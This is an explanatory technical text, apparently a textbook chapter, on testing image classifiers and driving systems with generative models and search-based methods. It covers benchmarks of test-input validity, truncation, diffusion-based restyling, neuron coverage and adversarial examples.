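A tester also needs to know what each picture should show. An autoencoder without labels can start from a real photograph whose label is known and alter its code slightly. Designers of a *conditional* GAN give the label to both networks, so that a flawless 7 labelled as a 5 tends to count as a fake. In a text-to-image diffusion model, another network turns the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. A program can strengthen the prompt's effect by making each prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

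prediction = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt)

Setting g, the *guidance scale*, to 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Higher values make the images follow the prompt more closely but also make them less varied.

With all of these methods, the tester assumes that the image shows what was requested. An image generated from a request for a pizza is labeled "pizza", although nobody has checked that it shows one.

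### How often the label holds

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often this presumption holds. They gave each kind of generator 100 starting points in each of five tasks and dropped any image the classifier already got wrong. A search program then altered the latent numbers of the rest until the classifier changed its answer. Two people judged what each resulting image showed. For the larger of two step sizes, the table shows how many of the images that changed the classifier's answer were valid and still showed the original class.

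| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures were usable tests. In the others, people saw a different class, saw none of the task's classes, or disagreed. Counting every changed answer as a mistake would have given about three times as many failures as people could confirm.

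The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits and house numbers. (The article reports that it preserved 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the figures are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven.) Its training data also gave it an advantage. The autoencoders and GANs were trained on the classifier's own training images, whereas the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a far larger collection before Maryam and colleagues tuned it. The benchmark therefore helps a tester choose among ready-made tools, but it can't separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its training data.

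Diffusion models are also slow. On CIFAR-10, the GAN took 1.7 milliseconds per image and the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds. The average diffusion search lasted 14 rounds of 25 images. If the program generates images one at a time, that takes about 11 minutes per starting point, and a search that used all 250 permitted rounds would take more than three hours.

### More valid or more varied

A tester can make a GAN's pictures more reliable by keeping them close to the average. The generators in the StyleGAN family first convert the random list into a second list, w, and draw the picture from that. *Truncation* moves w towards the mean w̄ of all such lists:

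w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 would make every seed give the same picture. If one of the numbers in w is 2.0 and its mean is 0.5, setting ψ to 0.6 moves it to 1.4. The distance between any two seeds' lists shrinks to 0.6 times its original value, so the formula itself causes some loss of variety.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured both effects in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* using Mimicry, a tool that blends the lists of two classes until the classifier's output changes. For each setting, they collected 25 of the resulting images, and two people decided whether each was a valid example of its intended class. The diversity score is the average difference between pairs of accepted images, measured by a neural network's responses to them.

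| Data set | Valid, no truncation | Valid, ψ = 0.6 | Diversity, no truncation | Diversity, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 44% | 80% | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 0.424 | 0.383 |

On MNIST, the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20 and diversity fell by about a fifth, which many testers would accept. On Fashion MNIST, only one more image was valid and diversity fell by nearly a third. On CIFAR-10, four more images were valid and diversity fell by a tenth, but the gain in valid images may be luck. If truncation had no effect, two groups of 25 images would differ by four or more valid images about 39% of the time. A difference as large as the one on MNIST would occur only 2% of the time, although 0.6 was also the best of the six fixed settings tried. With stronger truncation, at ψ = 0.5, the valid share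 fell back to 68% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10, and diversity fell further.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, stopping once the seed gave an acceptable starting image. On MNIST, this produced 15 valid images from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 with ψ fixed at 0.6, and the diversity score rose to 0.252. On CIFAR-10, the results were almost the same as without truncation.

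The diversity score doesn't show which images truncation removes. Truncation moves unusual seeds the most, because they are furthest from the mean it pulls them toward. A pedestrian generator that uses truncation would produce more upright adults in ordinary clothes and fewer people crouching behind a pushchair, whom the detector is more likely to miss.

### Rare cases

Even without truncation, a generator is weakest on the rare cases that testers most want, because its training data contains few or no examples of them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses Liu and Feng's phrase "curse of rarity" for the shortage of safety-critical events in driving data. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of driving videos on about 670 hours of recordings, which is 16,750 miles at an average of 25 miles an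 hour. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in 10 million miles, as in the earlier example of a long tail, the recordings will contain about 17 odd events, and more than 9,980 kinds will be missing.

A generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would produce rare events only as often as they occur in the recordings. The tester can prompt it for a rare event, but it will have few or no training examples to rely on. If the generator was trained on the same images as the system under test, as the autoencoders and GANs in the benchmark were, both will have the same gaps. For example, if the training images include no wheelchair users, the detector may miss them and the generator is unlikely to produce them.

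This limit applies less to general-purpose image models, because their training pictures cover much more than driving. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from NASA's Mars rovers to test a network that detects big rocks. They used a ready-made image-editing model to add dust storms, which the rover data did not contain, and the network failed on 2.4% of the edited pictures. The failures are a useful warning about dust storms, but the rate is a poor estimate of how often the network would fail in a real one, because the editing model presumably learned what dust looks like from pictures taken on Earth.

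### Adding rain, fog and snow

Much of the work on driving uses metamorphic testing, changing only the weather in a road photograph. In 2018, DeepTest added synthetic rain and fog to photographs and checked whether a steering network still gave roughly the same angle. DeepRoad, also in 2018, used a GAN to redraw sunny roads in rain or snow. It needed a collection of photographs for each kind of weather, and it tested networks on individual images rather than in a moving car.

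Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, restyled the frames of a simulator while a car was driving in it. The simulator still computed the car's movement, but the driving network saw the restyled picture. They compared three ways of making it:

- *Instruction editing* gives the model the frame and a command such as "change season to autumn". If the command has too much weight, the road may change shape.
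- *Inpainting* protects the road. The simulator supplies a mask of the road's pixels, and the model repaints everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then adds some noise to the whole picture and removes it again, with a map of the original edges as a guide, so that the old and new parts blend.

A diffusion model takes seconds per frame, which is too slow for a simulated drive. Baresi and colleagues therefore used 2,000 pairs of pictures to train a faster network to imitate each restyling. The network is *cycle-consistent*, meaning that one translator learns to convert frames from the simulator's style to the new one, another learns to convert them back, and training penalises any difference between the original frame and the one that returns. The faster network added only 2% to the simulation time.

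Across 108 drives with four lane-keeping networks, the restyled images exposed 600 failures, 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather settings. The increase came from unfamiliar conditions such as forest, night and dust storms. Restyled images of sunny, summer and afternoon conditions, which resembled the networks' training data, exposed no more failures than the simulator did.

Instruction editing found the most failures, but people rated its pictures the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the odd pictures may have misled the networks. The number of failures is therefore a poor way to rank generators, since one that produced random noise would probably cause the most. Some of the 600 failures may be false alarms, like those that Jannussi and colleagues saw in plain CARLA.

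The method also tests only changes to the network's input images. Baresi and colleagues excluded changes that would require different steering, and the simulated tyres keep the same grip when the image is changed to show winter.

### When more than the weather changes

A restyled frame can be an invalid test because the generative model has widened the road or added a junction. The steering angle that was right for the original frame is then wrong for the new one, and the tester wrongly blames the driving network. Cycle consistency doesn't prevent this, because one translator could move a bend and the other could move it back.

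Inpainting keeps the road exactly where it was, but it also leaves the road's surface unchanged. A real road in heavy rain is dark, shiny and full of reflections, and this is much of what makes its lane markings hard to see. The road in an inpainted rainstorm is still dry. Refinement can make the road match its surroundings, but it again risks changing the road's shape. A mask of the road also doesn't stop the model from altering a pedestrian on the pavement. To test the pedestrian detector, a tester would need to mask the people too, and the test images would then contain pedestrians untouched by the weather.

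Mozumder and colleagues checked how often prompted edits preserved the condition a test required. One of their rules was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane, so an edit could recolour that vehicle but not remove it. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the required condition according to automatic checks. The lowest figure was 71.4%, for edits that changed the density of trees beside a road with a green traffic light. The researchers looked at some of the rejected images and concluded that the check was too strict.

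When real failures are rare, even a small share of bad edits can account for many of the apparent failures. If 5% of edits remove the pedestrian, and the detector finds nobody in 6% of the edited images, up to five sixths of the apparent misses could be correct answers. A small share of bad edits can't explain one of the study's results, in which the network broke the rule in 39.7% of tests when the editor turned the vehicle ahead green.

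Editing latent numbers directly can also change more than the tester intended. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) look for single numbers in a StyleGAN that control one visible feature, such as glasses. Even in the best of the generator's lists of latent numbers, the features are only partly separate, scoring 0.75 out of 1. Adding glasses may therefore also alter an eyebrow or the shading beside it, and if the classifier then changes its answer, the eyebrow may be the cause.

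### Steering a diffusion model towards a failure

Instead of asking for a condition and waiting to see whether the system fails, a tester can use the system's own output to steer the picture. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, do this with a method called HyNeA:

1. A diffusion model draws a picture from noise, for example of a pizza, and the method checks that the classifier under test recognises it.
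2. The method copies part of the diffusion model. It freezes the original and adds the copy's output to it through connections that start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect.
3. It gives the copy the classifier's prediction as an input and chooses a wrong answer as the target.
4. It calculates how each constant in the copy affects the loss below, tracing the effect back through the classifier and every denoising step. It changes the constants slightly to reduce the loss, and draws the picture again.
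5. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

The loss for a classifier is

‖new picture − first picture‖ + [ln Σ exp(y_c) − y_t]

The first part measures how much the pixels have changed. In the second, y_c is the classifier's raw score for class c and y_t is its score for the wrong class being targeted, so the bracket shrinks as the target's score rises relative to the other classes' scores. The method requires no examples of failures, but the tester needs access to the classifier's internals.

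Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the diffusion-based generator from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. On ten classes of photographs and three classifiers, HyNeA and GIFTbench changed the classifier's answer in every attempt, and Mimicry did so in 82 to 95% of attempts. HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 classifier runs per test, compared with around 2,500 for Mimicry and 280 to 700 for GIFTbench. The difference in time was smaller because tracing effects back through a diffusion model is slow. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per test, and Mimicry took 109 to 121.

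Twenty people then rated a sample of the pictures:

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class still present | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rater unsure about the class | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Different pictures rated | 20 | 20 | 4 |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, but the comparison with GIFTbench uses only four pictures of pizzas and teddy bears. The raters agreed only moderately (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). HyNeA also used a newer diffusion model than GIFTbench, so part of its realism may come from better starting pictures rather than better steering.

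Raters did not confirm the original class in about a fifth of their answers on HyNeA's pictures, so some of the failures it found may be correct responses to a changed picture. A picture rated as highly realistic may also be one that a camera would never record. The loss rewards small changes that exploit one particular classifier, and people may not notice them.

Weissl and colleagues also tested an object detector on generated street scenes. HyNeA changed all five of the detector's most confident detections in every scene, while GIFTbench changed 72% of them on average. Nobody rated these scenes, so the only evidence that the objects were still there is a set of example pictures.

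### Driving world models

All the methods described so far produce single pictures or rely on a simulator for movement. A driving world model generates the pictures and the movement, including the movement of other traffic. Waymo has adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model, to generate camera and lidar data. According to Seo and colleagues, users can control the output through the car's actions, the layout of the scene and written instructions.

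BirdDreams, built by Seo and colleagues at Nvidia and KAIST, starts from one camera image and generates two videos in parallel. One shows the view from the car, and the other shows a plan of the road from above, with boxes for vehicles. Traffic is easier to learn from the plan because vehicles don't hide one another and a movement of ten pixels means the same distance everywhere. The plan also helps the video follow the car's path. When the car moves forward, the program slides the latest plan backwards, and when the car turns, it rotates the plan. The result shows how the scene would look if nothing else moved, and the network has to predict the rest.

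| What a tester would want to know | What Seo and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Does the view follow the requested path? | Measured: average error of 3.8 metres on Nvidia's recordings and 3.4 metres on nuScenes, a public data set |
| Do the videos resemble real ones? | Measured: closer to real video than five other models on a standard statistical distance |
| Do other drivers behave believably? | Measured: 25 people preferred BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and a similar model without the plan in 24% |
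| Does a following car brake when the test car cuts in? | Shown in selected examples |
| Would a driving system pass or fail as it does on the road? | Not in the main experiments |

The path error is about the width of a traffic lane. Some of it may come from the measurement method, which reconstructs the path from the video, and some may be error along the road rather than across it. The error is still large for a test like the earlier braking example, where the car stopped 0.9 metres from a pedestrian. BirdDreams reduced the error by about 35% compared with Nvidia's previous design, but on nuScenes another model, DrivingDojo, had only a slightly larger error, at 3.8 metres.

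The preference vote compares two generators only with each other, so both could produce traffic that is far from realistic. In 11% of all comparisons, viewers complained that vehicles in BirdDreams's video failed to react properly, and in 19% they made the same complaint about the other model's video. The true shares may be higher because viewers could report faults only in the video they liked less.

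Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier world models such as DriveGAN were useful mainly for training, because their learned physics could be wrong and their training data lacked crashes. BirdDreams can now generate collisions, which addresses part of the objection, but nobody has measured whether it generates them in the right situations.

Such errors do less harm in training than in testing, because a team that trains a driving network on generated video can check the result on real recordings and discard the video if it didn't help. Seo and colleagues have limited evidence from a check of this kind. They adapted BirdDreams itself to predict the car's path over the next three seconds, and on 100 real clips the error was 0.295 metres, compared with 0.318 for the version without the plan. A team that tests on generated video has no such check unless it repeats some of the scenes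 on a road or track, as the team with the child-sized dummy did to check its simulator.

That check is most clearly needed when random numbers determine the test result. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, BirdDreams generates two videos from the same image and manoeuvre, and the car crashes in only one. Real traffic is uncertain too, and a developer could usefully train on both outcomes. But if the car crashes in 30 of 100 such videos, the tester can't report a 30% crash risk without knowing that real drivers in that situation would fail to brake about as often as the generated ones.

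## Searching for inputs that make the system fail

If a driving system crashes once in a million tests, a tester who picks tests at random will wait a long time for a crash. *Search-based testing* uses the result of each test to choose the next one, so that the tests move towards a failure. Suppose a simulated car passes a parked van and a child steps out from behind it. A search for a collision needs four parts:

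- The *representation* is the list of numbers that describes a test, here the car's speed, the child's distance from the car and the brightness of the child's coat.
- The *change step*, or mutation, makes a new test from an old one, for example by moving the child half a metre closer.
- The *fitness score* measures how close the system came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between car and child.
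- The *stopping rule* ends the search, perhaps at the first collision or after 500 runs.

In the simplest method, *hill climbing*, the program changes one number, runs the test, and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. Suppose each of the three settings has 100 possible values and the car fails at only one of the million combinations. Random testing would need about half a million different tests on average. If each setting affects the gap independently of the others, the program can try every value of one setting, keep the best, and move on to the next, which takes at most 300 tests. This advantage disappears if the score is only pass or fail, just as afl makes no progress against a check that compares a whole password at once.

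Hill climbing can also get stuck at a near miss that every small change makes safer. A *genetic algorithm* reduces this risk by keeping a population of tests, combining parts of the better ones and dropping the worst.

### Searching the pixels

The most direct representation of an image is its pixels. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a tool of the same name that starts from an image to which several networks give the same label, c. It picks one of the networks and changes the image to raise this score:

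(other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron that is not yet active)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part. To find which pixels to change, the tool traces the score back through the networks to obtain the *gradient*, which is how much the score would rise if each pixel were made brighter. One such calculation covers all 784 pixels of a digit, whereas trial and error would need a run for each. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that users can also constrain the changes.

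The search succeeds when the networks disagree about an image. Nobody has to label it, because at least one network must be wrong if the image has a single correct label. But the tool can't find a mistake that all the networks share.

DLFuzz, from 2018, needs only one network. It compares the network's outputs before and after changing an image, and its score takes into account how far the changed image is from the original. According to *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), the images it produces look like blurred, noisy versions of the originals. DLFuzz works on stored single images, so it can't show whether a wrong steering angle would take a car off the road.

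### Searching a hand-made model

Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus to avoid such pictures. It traces a handwritten digit with smooth curves, each defined by a few *control points*. To change the digit, it moves one point slightly and redraws the digit from the new curves. The new digit may look odd, but its strokes are always smooth. For a lane-keeping car in a simulator, the control points lie along the road's centre line, so moving one changes a bend.

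DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. Such pairs mark the *frontier* at which the system starts to fail. The search improves two scores:

- It raises (distance to the nearest pair already found) − k × (distance between the two members), which spreads the pairs along the frontier and keeps the members of each pair alike.
- It lowers the product of the two members' safety margins. If the product is zero or negative, the score becomes −1.

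For a digit, the margin is the network's confidence in the right label minus its highest confidence in any other label. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. Margins of 0.6 and 0.2 give a pair a score of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If a change makes the second margin negative, the system fails on that input and the pair scores −1.

The search ran for 4,000 rounds with 100 pairs of digits and for 100 rounds with 12 pairs of roads. In each round, it could replace some of the weakest pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that had not yet produced a result.

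The frontier can help compare two networks. Riccio and Tonella found that the failing digits lay an average distance of 10.60 from a standard printed digit for a network with 99.1% accuracy, and 10.33 for one with 84.3%. The difference is small, but it was consistent enough over ten runs for each network that chance is an unlikely explanation. The DLFuzz distances were 9.89 and 9.98, too close to distinguish the networks.

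However, someone has to build such a model for each kind of input. Smooth curves describe a digit or a plain road well, but nobody has a short list of control points that describes a street full of pedestrians.

### Searching a latent space

SINVAD uses a variational autoencoder as its input model, so nobody has to write one by hand. To change an input, it alters the latent values, and the decoder generates an image from them.

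Kang and colleagues tested whether this matters by running nearly the same search on pixels and on latent numbers. The goal was a chosen level of *surprise*, which measures how unusual an image's effect inside the network is compared with the effects of the training images. If t is the target, the fitness is

|surprise(image) − t|

The pixel search and the latent search both began from random numbers, added a random amount to one number at a time, and kept each change that lowered the fitness. The two resulting images had the same fitness value, but the pixel search had produced static and the latent search had produced something like a digit. The fitness value therefore didn't measure whether an image was meaningful, which depended entirely on the space being searched.

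To look for failures, Kang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with a different fitness function. An image scores infinity if the classifier still gives it the seed's label. Otherwise, its score is the distance between its latent code and the seed's, which the search tries to minimize. In their example, the resulting image could be read as either a 4 or a 9. Searching for the smallest change that alters the label naturally leads to ambiguous images like this, which are awkward for a tester because an image with no clear label can't show that the classifier is wrong.

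Such a search can still be useful when no single image it finds is a good test. Kang and colleagues mixed up the labels of some 0s and 1s in the training data, then counted how often the search could alter an image of one digit so that the classifier labeled it as the other. The search succeeded steadily more often as they mixed up more labels, while the error rate on the ordinary test images hardly changed until the mixing was severe.

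| Tool | Where it searches | Change step | What the score favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | Follow the gradient | Disagreement between networks, newly active neurons | Changes a camera would seldom record |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | Follow the gradient | A changed answer close to the seed | Noisy pictures, single images only |
| DeepJanus | Control points | Move one point at random | Varied pairs on either side of a failure | Needs a hand-made model |
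| SINVAD | Latent numbers | Random changes and recombination | A changed answer close to the seed | Depends on the quality of the generator |

### Why a search drifts towards bad tests

A fitness score based on failure can be high because of a fault in the system or a fault in the image. A search over pixels can lower a digit classifier's confidence by making a 5 harder to read, which is often easier than finding a readable 5 that the classifier gets wrong. A search over a generator's latent codes stays closer to realistic images, but every generator produces poor images from some regions of its latent space, because few training images had codes there. The classifier is likely to fail on these images, so the search moves towards them. In a simulator, a search can similarly move towards errors in the simulated physics.

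A random sample contains bad pictures only as often as the generator produces them, whereas a search selects for them. The effect is therefore worst when the system under test is good, because it has few real faults to find and a larger share of the failures found are due to bad pictures.

### A thousand failures, by search and by chance

Byun and colleagues measured this effect in 2020. They trained autoencoders that take a label as well as latent numbers, so each generated picture came with an expected answer. They then collected 1,000 pictures that a classifier got wrong, leaving out near-duplicates. People then removed the invalid ones.

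One method drew latent numbers at random. The other used a *particle swarm*, a group of candidates that move through the latent space and are influenced by one another's results. The swarm tried to raise

w₁ × (e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ × Σ e^(−u²)

Here σ is the classifier's uncertainty, which the program estimates by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off. The second term is a sum over the latent numbers u and is largest when they are all zero. It is meant to keep the search near codes that were common in training. With two latent numbers, for example, the code (1, 1) is about 3,000 times as likely as (3, 3), so the decoder had little training on codes near (3, 3).

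| | Digits, search | Digits, random | Clothing, search | Clothing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Computing time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid among 1,000 failures | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Human checking per failure | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Total time per valid failure | 8.9 s | 3.1 s | 6.3 s | 3.5 s |

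For digits, the search took 1,070 seconds of computing and 1,700 seconds of human checking to find 310 valid failures, or about 8.9 seconds each. Random sampling took 342 seconds of computing and 1,700 seconds of checking to find 663, or about 3.1 seconds each. Adding computing time to human time is crude, but random sampling took less of both per valid failure.

The search increased valid failures from 0.22% to 9.3% of the generated digits, a factor of about 42. Invalid failures increased even more, from 0.11% to 21%, a factor of about 185, despite the term meant to keep the pictures plausible.

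Random sampling found valid failures faster partly because the classifier was so fast. Generating and testing a random digit took about a thousandth of a second, whereas the search spent a third of a second on each picture, much of it measuring uncertainty. If each test were a simulated drive that took a minute, and the same proportion of tests revealed valid failures, random sampling would need 453 tests, or seven and a half hours, for each valid failure, while search would need 11 tests, or 11 minutes. A driving test also gives a graded score, such as the distance from the lane edge, without extra runs.

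Byun and colleagues could not make the comparison on harder images. Their autoencoder generated CIFAR-10 images so blurred that some objects were unrecognisable, and it could not reliably generate realistic pictures of an airport runway. The Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images was 91 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for the runway, compared with 9 for digits.

### Later searches

Search has worked better with newer methods. Mimicry, the tool that blends the latent codes of two classes, uses a binary search to find where the classifier's answer changes. It tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten trials locate the change to within a thousandth of the path between the two codes. Merabishvili and colleagues found that this exposed more faults than randomly drawn, truncated codes and produced pictures that were more varied and more often valid.

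*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) improved the change step instead. The tool first computes a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. It then tends to move a control point in an important area, and can also use the map to choose the direction. Within half the permitted number of steps, it found up to 125% more failing digits and up to 27% more failing roads than DeepJanus's random moves did. The tool doesn't use a graded fitness score to select inputs, so the gain came from better changes.

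*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes an even simpler method, which moves a seed image's latent code 30% of the way towards the code of an image from another class in a single step. With equal budgets, this changed one digit classifier's answer 2,982 times, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry and 322 for SINVAD. It was also the fastest of the three, and its images stayed closest to their seeds.

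But a changed answer is not necessarily wrong, because an 8 that has moved halfway to a 9 may really have become a 9. Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of unstable behaviour, and their results support this caution. Longer steps produced more changed answers but also took the pictures further from their seeds. After three or four tenths of the way, the number of changed answers began to level off, while the pictures kept moving further away.

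These studies provide good evidence that directed changes find failures faster than undirected ones, but they don't establish how much effort it takes to find a valid failure. Of the three, only the study by Merabishvili and colleagues both compares a search with random latent codes and reports validity. It used a GAN, so its result can't be compared directly with the 2020 result for autoencoders. A tester with a fast classifier should still try random sampling first, because it is easy to run and provides a baseline for the search.

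### Neuron coverage as a guide

Fuzzers for ordinary software keep an input if it reaches new code. DeepXplore's authors looked for something similar inside a network and proposed *neuron coverage*:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test) / (all neurons)

A search can favour images that activate neurons no earlier test has activated. *DeepXplore* presents the share of neurons activated as a far more informative measure of testing than the share of code lines run. All 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks, so better tests could still score higher.

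Other experiments found neuron coverage much too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a result in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports that failures still turned up after coverage had reached 100%. The figures probably differ so much because they depend on the threshold and the network. With a low enough threshold, almost any image activates almost every neuron. Because changing the threshold can move the score that far, testers can't treat the score as a measure of how thorough their tests are.

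Researchers responded with finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several. One divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that the tests push above their highest training output. Searching for inputs that raise this second count is risky, because static and other meaningless images can easily produce outputs that no training image did.

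A more basic objection is that neuron coverage may have little to do with how well a network behaves. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that conclusion in its title. Coverage is useful for ordinary code because a bug in a line may appear only when that line runs, but a single neuron has no such separate function, since the network's output depends on how thousands of neurons combine.

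*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), the latest large comparison, suggests that neuron coverage is also an inefficient guide for the search. It tested 84 set-ups on four image datasets, altering the images with fog, blur, brightness and similar effects. It compared three neuron measures with four that use only the network's final internal summary of an image. The fastest, which measures how far images lie from the centre of their class, took 128 minutes on average. Plain neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long, and the k-multisection version took more than two days.

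The extra time brought little benefit. Whichever measure guided the search, coverage on the other measures ended up broadly similar. Retraining on the failures also helped about equally in every case, raising accuracy on other altered images by 77.5 percentage points on average. Those images came from the same kinds of alteration, so the gain doesn't show that the networks would cope with real fog. Every set-up used some coverage measure, so the study can't show whether using one is better than using none.

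The choice of seeds made a larger difference. An older strategy, from the tool TensorFuzz, obtained failures from only 7% of the available seeds. Limiting how often the program could return to the same seed raised this to 78%, which makes much better use of the labelled images a tester has paid for.

### Four generators compared

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests four tools on three classifiers. DeepHunter alters pixels, guided by coverage. DeepFault finds neurons that are often active when the network fails, then changes pixels to activate them. AdvGAN trains a generator to produce small disturbances, and SINVAD searches a latent space. Each tool started from ten groups of 100 correctly classified images.

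The table gives the share of seeds for which the tool found a changed answer, then the visual distance between the seed and the picture the tool produced. The distance measures how differently another network responds to the two pictures, so a lower value means they are more similar.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 0.45 | 72.0%, 0.23 | 34.0%, 0.22 |
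| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0%, 0.29 | 52.3%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |

SINVAD's score of 100%, the best fault-finding result in the table, is worthless because the images it generated were invalid. Its autoencoder could not handle ImageNet's large, varied photographs, and some of the images it produced were black. The classifier's answer changed for every image, and each change counted as a fault.

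Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more failures tend to produce less natural pictures, but their results only partly support this. DeepFault fits the pattern on both sets of photographs. However, AdvGAN found the most failures and produced the most natural pictures on digits, and SINVAD did poorly on both measures on CIFAR-10.

They also measure naturalness by closeness to the seed, which favours tools that barely change the picture. A 5 with faint noise all over it can score well even though nobody's handwriting looks like that, while a natural 5 in a different style can score badly. The comparison is useful for choosing a tool that makes small disturbances, but of little use for finding the one that produces the most believable new inputs.

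No tool was consistently best, so a team would need to try several on its own data. Running time may determine which one it chooses. AdvGAN took one minute per ImageNet picture, while DeepHunter took 18 minutes, and only about 2% of the pictures DeepHunter made changed the system's output.

### Changes too small to see

Some searches find *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Testers disagree about how much these examples matter.

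Adversarial examples exist because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either a or −a. If an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount δ in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by naδ. If camera noise changes the values by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by only √n × aδ. The attacker's change is √n times as effective, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 2,500 times for a colour camera frame. Real networks are more complicated, but over very small changes they behave roughly like such a sum.

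This is also the main reason to doubt that adversarial examples matter in ordinary use. Noise would have to push all 784 pixels of a digit image in the right directions at once, a chance of 1 in 2^784, or about 1 in 10^236. Byun and colleagues call unrealistic inputs false alarms unless the tester assumes an adversary. Kang and colleagues add that a developer who finds such a failure may not know how to fix it, or whether it needs fixing.

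Systems that someone has a reason to attack, such as those that check faces at a border or filter forbidden images, need adversarial tests. An attacker will search for inputs that make the system fail, just as a tester does, so it does not matter how unlikely those inputs are to occur by accident. Chen and colleagues consider pixel-changing tools suitable for testing security and robustness, but not for testing how a network handles new situations.

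Adversarial tests can be useful even without an attacker, because if no change of size δ can alter the system's answer, then neither can camera noise or any other ordinary disturbance of that size. But a search can miss a change that would alter the answer. Ruling one out requires a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder. If the search does find such a change, we learn almost nothing about how often ordinary noise would cause errors.

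Whether a tester should include these inputs therefore depends on what an attacker could change. Somebody who wants to make a car misread a speed-limit sign can put tape on the sign, but usually can't edit the pixel values from the car's camera. A useful test would be to put a printed pattern on the sign and check whether it still causes a misreading from different distances and angles. Changing each pixel of one stored frame tests an attack that few people could carry out on a moving car.

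### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

Searches of driving scenes can also produce meaningless inputs, just as searches of images can produce meaningless pictures. In the example of the child and the van, the easiest way to cause a collision is to have the child appear right in front of the bumper. The car in the earlier braking example needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the child appears 5 metres ahead, the car will still be doing 38 km/h when it hits the child, even if it brakes instantly. Engineers learn little from that crash, but a search that minimises the gap will produce many like it.

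One remedy is to run each scene twice, once with the system and once with a *reference driver*, a simple program that reacts after a fixed delay and then brakes hard. The fitness becomes

(system's speed at impact) − (reference driver's speed at impact)

A driver who stops in time has an impact speed of zero. If the system and the reference driver hit the child at about the same speed, the score is near zero and the search gives that scenario low priority. If the reference driver stops in time and the system hits the child at 20 km/h, the score is 20, and the engineers have a failure to fix.

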